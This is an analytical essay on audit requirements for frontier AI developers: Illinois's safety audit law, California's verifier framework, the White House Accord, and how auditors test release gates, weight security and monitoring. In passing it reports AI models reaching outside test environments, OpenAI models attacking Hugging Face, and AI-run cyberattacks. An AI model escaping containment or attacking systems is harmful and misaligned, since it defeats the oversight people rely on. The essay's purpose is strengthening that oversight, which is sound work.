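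The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This paragraph describes the engrossed text, whose audit terms match those in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley's summary of the signed act. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the security of model weights and the use of models inside the company. It addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident in which a model helps create a weapon, acts criminally without meaningful human oversight or evades control. To qualify, the incident must also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

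The auditor checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with these duties and describes any material deviations. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry them out.

Illinois therefore leaves most of the criteria to the developer. Suppose one developer's framework promises that the head of safety will approve every release. If the auditor finds 2 releases out of 30 without a signature, the report may have to describe the failure, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty. If a second developer writes that it "may" consult outside experts before a release, it could consult nobody and still get a clean report. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which supports the law, warns that several developers' frameworks already contain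 promises this vague. The law gives developers a reason to write more vague promises, because they can be fined for breaking specific ones.

The law requires the auditor to work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not define the phrase. In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" normally refers to the standards for auditing financial statements, which do not fit a safety framework. The AICPA's attestation standards fit better, because accountants already use them to report on whether an organisation has complied with a law. A court or the state could read the phrase to mean the attestation standards, but nobody has yet confirmed that reading.

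The law gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. But it does not mention access to the model itself, and a developer could argue that "materials" means documents. The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions could conflict with the duty to follow auditing standards, which require auditors to keep a record detailed enough for another experienced auditor to understand what they did and why.

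The independence rule bars the auditor and the developer from having a "financial interest" in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. This clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. Other kinds of dependence are harder to classify. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on a state senator's website. METR would probably not count as having a financial interest in OpenAI, but few nonprofits could pay for such an investigation without the company's help.

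Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The law sets no date for completing the audit, so a developer that hires its auditor in January 2028 could publish the first report many months later.

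Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues' estimate for an audit that gives reasonable assurance also starts at $1 million, so skipping the first audit might cost a developer no more than paying for it. The penalties apply only to developers. Auditors are not licensed or inspected, so one who signs a careless report can't lose a licence or fail an inspection.

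### The missing profession

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), who run a company that sells AI assurance, argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law depends on "a profession that does not exist". Accounting firms can check an organisation against a written framework but still have to add expertise in frontier models to their methods. Specialised evaluators have that expertise but mostly test models, and many have research relationships with the developers they would audit. Malackowski and Malackowski go too far in thinking the law forbids such relationships, because it bars financial interests, and a research partnership need not involve one.

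They do not consider the missing profession a flaw in the law. In their view, someone always learns to measure a new technology first, and a profession then forms around the measurement. They cite Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator started in 1894 to test electrical products, and the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which they credit with building a profession of independent auditors.

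These examples are weaker support for the Illinois law than they first appear. Underwriters Laboratories grew out of insurers' demand for safer products, not a legal requirement to test them. Congress required audits in the 1930s, but American states had licensed accountants since 1896, so a profession already existed to do the work. Illinois is requiring audits while AI auditing is at an earlier stage.

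NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that the audit requirement was impossible to meet because there were no recognised standards, methods or certified auditors for frontier safety. It wanted lawmakers to drop the audits or commission a study first, and to require audits only once the necessary standards and auditors existed.

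"Impossible" is an exaggeration, because an accountant working with a competent expert could use existing assurance standards to check whether a developer followed its own release rule. NetChoice also attacked a ban on "unreasonable" catastrophic risk and a definition of child safety risk, but neither is in the engrossed text's safety provisions. Its point about vague terms is better. The definition of catastrophic risk does include "meaningful human oversight", and two auditors could easily disagree about whether a developer's framework covers a system that a person checks once a day.

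### California, Virginia and Congress

California has started with the auditors instead. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. By the start of 2028, a state agency must decide how to designate, and when to suspend, "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. It must convene working groups on standards and criteria, with members including AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

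The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly says that no developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Developers do get a modest incentive. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

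According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level for legal compliance and an advanced level for best practice. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant qualifies. California could therefore approve two competent auditors who would reach different conclusions about the same model.

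A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published in October 2026 by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition. This goes further than SB 813 because it could stop a discredited auditor from working. A firm that performs Illinois's audit at a developer's California headquarters may also have to register, depending on how California applies the law.

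Virginia currently neither requires AI audits nor licenses AI auditors. It has chosen to study the problem first, much as NetChoice asked Illinois to do. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to investigate licensing AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act. It had not become law by late October, when the Transparency Coalition still described federal safety law as something for the future. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late unless developers keep records as they work and someone truly independent verifies them. The point about records also applies to Illinois, where developers must have a framework starting on the same day they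 must hire an auditor. An auditor in 2028 may therefore find little written evidence about models trained in 2027.

Federal rules could eventually replace Illinois's audit. The Illinois act lets developers comply through a designated federal law, regulation or guidance document if it requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on a pledge. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. It followed a series of incidents in which companies' models had reached outside their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

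1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

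This structure is sensible and resembles how banks and other large companies organise their controls. But the accord creates no legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The accord is unlikely to satisfy the Illinois exemption, which depends on a federal measure that requires audits.

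Desai, whose firm would gain from stricter rules, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the promise through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls and agree on a scope that leaves out the greatest risks. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the problem, because an evaluator might measure how well a model can hack without checking whether the company's monitoring would catch it doing so.

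The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor and form their internal teams by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting by the end of January, but have set no date for completing an audit.

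The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the controls. An auditor hired in December might have no suitable criteria to audit against. The company could ask the auditor to help write the standards, but the auditor would then be judging its own work.

### The case for legislating first

Supporters of the Illinois law argue that waiting for standards could mean waiting indefinitely. Without a mandate, companies have little reason to pay for audits, so auditors have little reason to develop methods for them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the mandate to speed up the development of expertise and standards, and thinks 2028 leaves enough time. It also points out that the requirement is fairly modest, because the auditor checks whether a developer followed its framework, not whether its models are safe.

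Delay can also lead to a requirement being dropped. New York State's legislature passed a similar audit provision in its RAISE Act, but negotiators removed it after months of heavy influence from the AI industry. Developers in the state now publish frameworks and report incidents without an independent auditor checking them.

Opponents can point to the risk that the details are never worked out. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents but left important definitions for later. Four years on, there was still no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal AI framework. The critique also objects that the framework would leave a government body to develop tests for dangerous abilities later, together with the companies it would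 be testing. Assessing AI is still "an open technical and policy challenge", as the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) puts it, and a legal deadline cannot guarantee that researchers will solve it.

The older audit laws offer some support to each side. Within about two years of becoming law, the DSA produced yearly audits of the world's largest platforms by established firms with legal rights of access. Nothing comparable existed when audits were voluntary. But the first reports still relied partly on the platforms' own definitions. New York City wrote a precise formula before it began enforcing Local Law 144, but most employers that researchers checked still published no audit. The main requirements of the EU's AI Act depended on standards that arrived late, and lawmakers postponed the requirements.

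After Congress required audits, American accountants took years to develop auditing standards, even though the profession was licensed and a federal regulator was already in place. They did so only after a large fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company whose auditors had approved accounts that included millions of dollars of inventory that did not exist. After the fraud came to light in 1938, accountants agreed that auditors should normally observe a client's inventory count. They adopted their first general set of auditing standards a decade later.

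On balance, Illinois was right not to wait. An audit of whether developers keep their promises is feasible now, and the reports should show which promises are too vague to check. The law's main weakness is that it assigns nobody to turn "generally accepted auditing standards" into rules for these audits. California's agency will work on criteria for auditors, but its deadline is 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit requirement begins. The agency also doesn't have to define what an adequate safety framework contains.

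The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that Illinois's emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. In 2027, the agency could, for example, name the assurance standards it expects auditors to follow, set a minimum sample of releases and specify when auditors need access to a model. Otherwise, its first scheduled chance to recommend changes is a report due by 1 January 2029, after the first year of audits.

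## What an internal control is and how an auditor tests one

Illinois will require auditors to assess a developer's internal controls, and the White House Accord calls for an internal team and an outside auditor to check them, but neither specifies how to test a control. Accountants have detailed methods for testing controls, and most of them work well for AI developers. Their rules for choosing a sample are a poor fit, because a company may pay 100,000 invoices a year but release only ten models.

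### Start with the failure

A developer's red team counts as a control only when the developer has named the failure it should prevent or detect, such as "a model that can help a novice make a biological weapon reaches customers without extra safeguards". An auditor can then ask whether the team would find that ability and whether anyone would stop the release. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, suggests auditors ask "what could go wrong?" about each important account. An auditor of an AI developer could ask the same about each step between training a model and releasing it.

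A preventive control stops a failure before it happens. For example, deployment software might refuse to load any model that lacks an approval. A detective control finds a failure afterwards. For example, staff might compare the models running on the company's servers with the list of approvals every Monday. Detection is useful only if someone can still limit the damage. The Monday check would let the company withdraw an unapproved model within a week, but a weekly check for stolen weights would come too late, because the company could not make the thief delete the copy.

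Many preventive controls divide a task between people. The *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, explains that someone who controls several steps can both cause a problem and conceal it. An engineer who runs safety tests should therefore be unable to edit the stored results.

Process-level controls apply to one activity, such as approving a release. Entity-level controls apply across the company, and the PCAOB distinguishes among these by their precision. A board that takes safety seriously makes every other control more likely to work, but it would not catch an unapproved release. A monthly review of release files might show that staff are skipping steps, so an auditor who finds that the review works can test other controls less. If a board committee examined the full test results for every model before release, that control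 might be precise enough that the auditor need not test any others for the same risk.

Senior managers can also override controls. A chief executive who wants to launch before a rival may be able to order staff to skip the approval. One remedy is to have the deployment software notify the board whenever anyone makes an exception.

### Where the practice comes from

American companies mostly organise their controls around a framework that COSO, a group of five accounting and finance associations, published in 1992 and revised in 2013. The framework has five components: the control environment (chiefly the attitude of the people in charge), risk assessment, control activities such as approvals, information and communication, and monitoring.

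The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB after the Enron scandal, requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. Auditors of the larger companies must give their own opinion of those controls, using the same framework as the managers. These opinions cover only financial reporting, so a listed AI developer could receive a clean opinion without anyone looking at its safety tests.

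Computers had already forced auditors to decide how closely to examine a system. Some audited "around" the computer by comparing its input documents with its printouts. If a timesheet showed 40 hours at $10 an hour and the payslip showed $400, the auditor did not need to look at the payroll program. Others audited "through" the computer by testing the program itself, for example by entering 400 hours for one employee in one week to see whether the program rejected them.

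Auditing around the computer works only if the auditor can trust the documents. At Equity Funding, an American insurer that collapsed in 1973, staff used computers to create records of tens of thousands of policies that did not exist, and the auditors missed the fraud for years. An AI auditor can read the software that enforces a release rule because engineers wrote it as instructions that people can read, but a model's weights contain no such instructions.

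### Design and operation

Under the PCAOB's standard, a control is well designed if it would prevent or detect the failure when competent people with the right authority followed it as written. It operates effectively if such people actually follow it. Auditors usually check the design first, because confirming that staff followed a procedure is of little use if the procedure doesn't work.

Suppose a control requires two senior engineers to approve every request to copy a model's weights. The control is poorly designed if backup software copies the weights every night to a server that 50 other people can read. Even if the design is sound, the control is operating poorly if one engineer has given the other a password so that requests go through faster.

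*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites Boeing's 737 MAX as a case of failed operation, in which audits showed that staff systematically failed to follow the company's documented procedures. Auditors who see only policies and procedures can judge a control's design but cannot tell whether it works in practice.

To check the design, an auditor often performs a walkthrough, following one request from start to finish with the same documents and software that staff use and asking them at each step what the rules require. To check the operation, the auditor can use four kinds of test, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

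1. Inquiry. The auditor asks the two engineers how they decide. They may describe the policy and not what they do, and the PCAOB does not accept inquiry alone as sufficient.
2. Observation. The auditor watches them handle a request. They will probably take more care than usual with an auditor in the room.
3. Inspection. The auditor reads past requests, with the reasons given and the times of approval. The records cover the whole year, but an approval on file does not prove that anyone thought about it.
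4. Reperformance. The auditor takes past requests, applies the company's rule independently and checks whether the engineers reached the same decisions.

Inspection is not always possible, because some controls, such as managers' attitudes, leave no documents behind.

### A release gate, step by step

The developer that promised not to release any model until it had passed its safety tests could turn that promise into a gate with five steps:

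1. The safety team writes a plan for testing dangerous capabilities and sets the pass marks.
2. Testers run the final version of the model and store the raw results where they cannot edit them.
3. Software calculates a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. The head of safety reads the results and approves or rejects the release.
5. The deployment software loads a model only if its fingerprint matches an approval.

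Before looking at results, the auditor should decide what counts as a deviation, meaning a case where staff did not follow the control. GAO's example for payments is "invoice not approved and initialed by an authorized individual". For the gate, a deviation might be any release with a missing test result, a late or unauthorised approval, or a fingerprint that does not match.

Next, the auditor needs a complete list of releases, checked against deployment logs and change records. The Cloud Security Alliance wants the sample to include minor updates, specialised variants and emergency releases as well as major launches. Emergency releases deserve particular attention because staff in a hurry have the most reason to skip a step.

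The auditor can then look for each way the gate could fail.

| How the gate could fail | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Staff give one customer a preview without using the gate | Deployment logs and customer contracts, compared with the list of approvals |
| The tests are too easy, or testers give up too soon | The test plan, raw transcripts, and the time and computing power spent |
| Someone lowers a pass mark after seeing the scores | The edit history of the test plan |
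| Staff retrain the model after testing | Fingerprints of the tested and released weights |
| The product team loosens a filter after the sign-off | Change records for the whole system, not just the model |
| The head of safety signs without reading | The time between opening the results and signing; questions asked; past rejections |
| An executive overrules a failed test | Exception records, internal messages and board minutes |
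| Someone backdates a signature | Logs that staff cannot edit |

The last check also depends on the company's clocks. The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to confirm that all systems use a reliable time source. If the approval system's clock runs an hour behind the deployment system's, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the signature came before the launch.

The auditor should interview testers, release engineers and product managers separately from the head of safety, and ask each when the gate last delayed a release. Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors look for documented cases in which the company's safety framework stopped or changed a decision, and for launches that went ahead despite unresolved objections. If the head of safety has approved 30 out of 30 releases, the models may all have been safe, or the gate may be a formality. One well-documented rejection would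 be better evidence that the gate works than ten more approvals.

The auditor could reperform the control by rescoring the raw test results and comparing the scores with the pass marks. The auditor could also try to load three harmless dummy models on a copy of the deployment system: one with no approval, one that failed its tests and one altered after approval. The gate should block all three. These are tests of controls because the auditor is repeating or challenging the company's own procedure. Writing new tests to find out what the model can do would be a substantive procedure, which checks the model directly.

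Suppose the auditor finds that one of the year's ten releases went live three hours before the head of safety approved it, and that the model turned out to be harmless. The PCAOB would not dismiss a similar lapse in a financial control just because it caused no harm. It judges the severity of a weakness by how likely the control is to miss a problem and how large the problem could be, not by whether one has already occurred. GAO similarly says that finding no errors in the accounts is not evidence that the controls over them work.

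The auditor should find out why the release went early. A mistake about time zones is easier to fix than a manager's decision to ignore the rule. The auditor should also check whether another control would have caught a dangerous model in those three hours. If so, the weakness is less serious.

### Why ten releases are too few

When a control operates thousands of times a year, an auditor can test a random sample. Suppose it fails in a share *f* of cases. The chance that any one case is clean is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* independent cases are all clean is (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The auditor picks the highest failure rate that would be tolerable, then chooses *n* so that a control failing that often would be unlikely to produce a clean sample. Solving for *n* gives:

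n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable failure rate)

For 95% confidence and a tolerable rate of 5%, the required sample size is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95), or 58.4, which rounds up to 59 clean cases. *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020), from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, derives the same formula and answer for food inspectors testing for violations.

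GAO normally uses 90% confidence, which requires a sample of 45 cases with no deviations. Allowing for one deviation requires 78 cases, and allowing for two requires 105. The auditor generally has to choose the sample size in advance, and can't respond to a deviation in the first 45 cases by testing more until the results look better. GAO accepts 90% because its auditors also learn about controls in other ways, including direct checks of the accounts.

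A developer with ten releases a year would need almost six years to produce 59 cases. By then it would have replaced its tests, many of its staff and all of its models, so an auditor would learn little about the current gate from the early cases.

The auditor can inspect all ten releases, which removes the sampling error. That is enough to report whether the developer followed its rule that year, but it does not show that the gate is reliable. A gate that fails 5% of the time would still produce ten clean releases in 60% of years, and one that fails 20% of the time would in about 11%. By the formula, ten clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 26% at 95% confidence.

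In practice, auditors may test far fewer. According to Wolters Kluwer, which sells audit software, a customary guide is to test 2 cases of a monthly control, 8 of a weekly one and 30 of a daily one. Ten releases a year is close to monthly, so an auditor following the guide might test only two. If two of the ten releases had broken the rule, a random sample of two would miss both 62% of the time. Wolters Kluwer also warns that auditors often find exceptions at large companies whose controls appear strong.

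A tolerable rate of 5% is also hard to defend here, because one dangerous release in 20 could be a disaster, while a company can survive paying one invoice in 20 without the right initials. Lowering the rate to 1% would require about 300 clean cases, or 30 years of releases.

Counting smaller events does not solve the problem. If each release involved 40 separate tests, the auditor would have 400 test records a year and could easily sample 59. But the auditor would learn from them whether testers kept proper records, not whether the head of safety approved releases on time. The records would not be independent either, since one badly configured tool could spoil all 40 tests for a release.

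Automating the gate helps more. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that relies on a person, if the company also controls its computer systems well. A program applies the same rule each time until somebody changes it, so the auditor can test the deployment software with a few dummy models and concentrate on who can change its code. GAO calls controls over such changes "general controls" because many other controls depend on them. A large developer might change this kind of software hundreds of times a year, which is enough for the auditor to draw a proper sample of changes.

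The auditor cannot use automation to judge whether the safety tests were demanding enough. There is no good alternative to reading all ten files closely, with help from someone who knows how to test models.

### Data, weights, monitoring, incidents and internal use

The same approach works for a developer's other controls, though the best test depends partly on how often each control operates.

| Area | Failure | Example of a control | How an auditor could test it |
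|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Instructions for making a pathogen enter the training set | A filter checks every batch of text | Plant known examples in a copy of a batch and see whether the filter removes them |
| Weight security | An insider copies the weights | Two people approve each request for access | Compare the accounts that have access with the approvals; try to get in from an unauthorised account |
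| Monitoring | Customers misuse the model and nobody notices | Software flags suspicious use, and staff review it within a day | Sample 59 flagged cases; send planted examples of misuse |
| Incident response | The company cannot withdraw a harmful model quickly | A team on call can restore an earlier version | Run an unannounced drill and time it; read the files on past incidents |
| Internal use | Staff use an unreleased model for work that nobody approved | Managers approve each project and software logs its use | Compare computing records with the list of approved projects |

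For weight security, the list of accounts must cover software as well as people. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to obtain a list of every person and automated system, such as a training pipeline, that can modify a model. Auditors should then check that unauthorised staff cannot start retraining a model. An auditor who looked only at employees' accounts could miss an AI agent with permission to overwrite the weights.

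Monitoring is the control best suited to statistical sampling, because a popular model may produce thousands of flagged conversations a week. A sample of these shows how well staff handled them, but not whether the software missed other misuse. The planted examples test for that. Monitoring can also stop working without anyone noticing, so the Cloud Security Alliance wants companies to alert the responsible person immediately when it fails. An auditor could test this by disconnecting one log on a test system and checking whether that person is alerted.

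Serious incidents are rare, so auditors have few real cases to examine and drills matter more. The auditor should also check that investigators would have enough evidence after an incident. Gomez and colleagues give an invented audit finding in which a company's logs kept too little of each conversation and routine deletions removed key data before the investigation began. A response team at such a company might act quickly and still never learn what went wrong.

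The release gate may not cover internal use, because the company can run a model for months before releasing it. Gomez and colleagues report that outside audits and evaluations largely left out the risks of this period. A developer could cover this period with a second gate that requires a smaller set of tests before staff first use a model, and more tests before the model gets access to sensitive systems. The second gate would operate more often than the release gate, giving the auditor more cases to examine.

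### Internal audit and how fast findings go stale

An outside auditor may visit once a year, but a company's internal auditors can test controls year-round. Gomez and colleagues examine how a frontier developer could set up an internal audit team that would report to the board. They divide the team's work into three layers.

| Layer | What internal auditors examine | What they would still not know | How fast findings go stale |
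|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests are accurate and filters withstand attack | Whether someone could steal the weights | Fast, as attackers find new methods and developers change models |
| System | Whether access limits, logs, monitoring and incident response work | How dangerous the model is, or how often attacks on it succeed | At a medium rate, as engineers change the infrastructure |
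| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions, with the right information | Whether the technical controls work | Slowly, as companies seldom change who decides |

An audit of the release gate would cover all three layers. At the model layer, auditors would check the quality of the tests; at the system layer, the fingerprints and deployment software; and at the governance layer, the head of safety's authority to stop a launch. A company could do well on one layer and badly on another. The credit agency Equifax had procedures for handling incidents and a documented list of risks, but it left a known software flaw unpatched, and hackers exploited it in the company's 2017 data breach.

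Gomez and colleagues think yearly audits suit governance and the more stable system controls. They suggest auditing models and the fastest-changing systems two to four times a year when something justifies it, such as a serious incident or an unexpected jump in ability. After a sudden problem, a rapid review could give limited assurance within six to eight weeks. Software could check some system controls continuously, but the software would then need auditing too. More frequent audits leave the safety staff who answer auditors' questions with less time for safety work.

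An annual audit plan can become outdated within months. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people closely directed its model. Three months later, it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done 80–90% of the work. An internal audit team that had ranked the company's risks that summer would have needed to rank them again before the end of the year.

The ratings in the table are judgments, and the rating of "slowly" for governance looks optimistic for a fast-growing company. Gomez and colleagues themselves note that Anthropic doubled its workforce to 1,300 by 2025 and that reorganisations can change who reports to whom long before the next audit. A developer should have its release gate retested whenever it appoints a new head of safety or moves that person under a different executive.

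Companies can hire their own internal auditors, pay an outside firm to do the work, or combine the two. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. For frontier developers, Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. This would keep the most sensitive material inside the company while adding skills and some independence.

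The specialists could end up relying on what the company tells them. Gomez and colleagues' example of the combined approach is METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR worked mainly from the company's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. The PCAOB classes written answers and interviews as inquiry, which it ranks as the weakest kind of test. Internal auditors with full access could inspect the sensitive evidence, and the outside specialists could then reperform a sample of the internal auditors' work on the company's premises.

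## The argument that auditing controls is enough

An auditor can learn a lot about a release gate from logs, fingerprints and interviews without looking inside a model. If that is enough, developers could keep their models' weights, activations and gradients private and still give outsiders good reason to trust them. The argument has four premises:

1. People who rely on an audit mainly need to know that the company finds and fixes faults.
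2. Well-designed controls that operate as intended do find and fix faults.
3. An auditor can verify these controls without seeing model internals.
4. Inspecting the internals would add too little to justify its cost and risk.

The argument has a strict and a moderate version. In the strict version, the auditor tests the company's controls and never checks a model directly. In the moderate version, the auditor also sends the model prompts and reads its answers, but does not examine its internals. How financial auditors work is a strong reason to reject the strict version, but a much weaker reason to reject the moderate one.

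### What people need to know from an audit

A hospital that subscribes to an AI system for a year will probably use several versions of it. Major frontier models come out roughly every 110 days, according to Gomez and colleagues. If an auditor spent 90 days examining a model after its release, the findings would apply to the newest version for only about 20 days. The hospital may be better off knowing that the developer tests every version, investigates complaints and withdraws a version that turns out to be unsafe.

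Controls also cover dangers that examining a model would not reveal, such as an employee copying the weights. Gomez and colleagues argue that the worst risks increasingly depend on such failures rather than on isolated faults in a model.

Finding and fixing a fault is enough only when someone can still undo the harm. Suppose a model gives a customer working instructions for making a pathogen. The company notices within an hour and fixes the model by the next morning. Its controls worked, but the customer still has the instructions. A regulator deciding whether to allow the model's release would have needed to know what the model could do.

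A defender can reply that for irreversible harms, the company must find the fault before release. This change is reasonable, but it makes the second premise much harder to defend, because the controls would have to catch nearly every dangerous model the first time and the auditor would need some way to tell that they do.

### Whether good controls catch faults

The substantive claim in the second premise is that an auditor can recognise a well-designed control. The premise otherwise sounds true by definition, because a safety test that misses a dangerous ability is badly designed, however carefully the testers ran it.

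An auditor can usually check whether a control over payments works. If the control is supposed to stop duplicate payments, the auditor can look for duplicates in the bank statements. An auditor has no equivalent record to check a safety test against, because nobody has a complete list of what the model can do.

If a developer's gate has stopped three dangerous releases, that is some evidence that the gate works. But the developer doesn't know how many others got through, and so can't tell whether the gate stopped three out of three or three out of ten.

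Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known criticism of auditing controls in *The Audit Explosion* (1994) and *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can't directly check everything a large organisation does, so they increasingly check the systems its managers use to check it. Power called this the "control of control". In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended this style of audit from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor could examine a university's procedures for reviewing its teaching without attending a lecture.

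Power described two ways this can go wrong. Staff may keep the paperwork for auditors separate from their real work, so the audit changes nothing. At an AI developer, the safety team might file a perfect test plan for every release while executives decide privately when to launch. Staff may instead change their work to suit the auditors. Testers might choose multiple-choice tests over long attempts to misuse the model because the tests produce neat scores, while transcripts of the attempts are hard to grade.

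Power's books interpret how auditing spread but don't measure how often audits of controls fail, and a British hospital in the 1990s has little in common with an AI developer. The criticism is also weaker when auditors test a control instead of reading about it. For example, an auditor can try to load an unapproved model onto a copy of the deployment system to see whether the gate blocks it. This tests whether the gate enforces the company's decision about a model, but not whether that decision was right, which depends on the model itself.

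Managers who override controls are a more serious problem. At the American telecoms company WorldCom, senior finance executives had staff record ordinary running costs as investments in 2001 and early 2002, which inflated profits by billions of dollars. Approvals did not prevent this because the instructions came from the top of the approval chain. WorldCom's internal auditors found the fraud by searching the accounting entries directly.

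A committee of WorldCom's board later examined why the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had missed the company's accounting fraud. It found that Andersen had focused on identifying risks and assessing controls instead of the traditional direct testing of the accounts. Andersen had also accepted WorldCom's refusal to give it access to the computerised general ledger, which contained the fraudulent entries. An AI auditor who agrees never to look inside the model would be in a similar position.

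Tamper-proof logs and automatic notices to the board make overrides harder to hide, but they help much less if the board is as eager as the chief executive to beat a rival to market.

### Approvals without understanding

A control can also fail without anyone breaking a rule, because the person who approves something may not understand it. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

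They also measured how closely people review code in 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the median regular contributor increased the amount of code they submitted by 183%. Over the same period, the number of comments human reviewers made per 1,000 lines fell to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46% for other changes, excluding those by accounts that submit code in bulk.

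Yet the share of those other changes that received a formal review from someone else stayed at about 80%. An auditor who counted only reviews would have seen no decline. Fewer comments do not prove reviewers understand less, since the code may contain fewer obvious mistakes or people may discuss it elsewhere. Frontier developers' private code may also receive more or less attention than open-source code.

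In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed "comprehension audits", which would test whether staff understand their own work. Auditors embedded in the company would choose a piece of research, such as a new training method, and study it without telling the people responsible. They would then call those people to a meeting at short notice and question them for perhaps 90 minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Staff could use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

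Each important aspect of the design, code and research process would need an adequate explanation from at least one person. The auditors would then grade the work as a pass, conditional pass or failure. If the work failed, the company would pause any release that depended on it until the team fixed the problem. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

A large developer completes many more pieces of research than it releases models, so random sampling works better for auditing research than for auditing a release gate. If staff would fail on a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on only 5%, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

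Comprehension audits would address the problem of empty approvals, but they are untested in practice, and two auditors might grade the same answers differently. The proposal also would not require staff to explain why a model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can. This limit matters for the second premise, because a team could understand every line of its training code, pass the audit and still not know what dangerous abilities the training had produced.

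### What financial auditors do

Accountants have tested controls for decades, and good controls let them do less direct checking. But International Standard on Auditing 330 (ISA 330) doesn't let them rely on controls alone. The edition used in Britain, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330 (Revised July 2017)* (2022), requires substantive procedures for every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, whatever level of risk the auditor has assessed. Even if a retailer has excellent controls over its stock, the auditor must check the stock figure directly.

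The standard's guidance, reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, gives two reasons. Auditors assess risk by judgment and may miss something, and controls have inherent limits, including managers' ability to override them. Both apply at least as strongly to AI, because auditors have much less experience in judging which models are risky and executives have strong incentives to launch quickly.

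ISA 330 also offers some support for auditing controls, because it requires the auditor to test them when direct checks alone can't provide enough evidence. This is often the case at a company that processes millions of sales automatically and keeps no paper records. It would also be the case for AI, because no auditor can try every possible prompt. The standard therefore supports testing controls in addition to inspecting the model directly.

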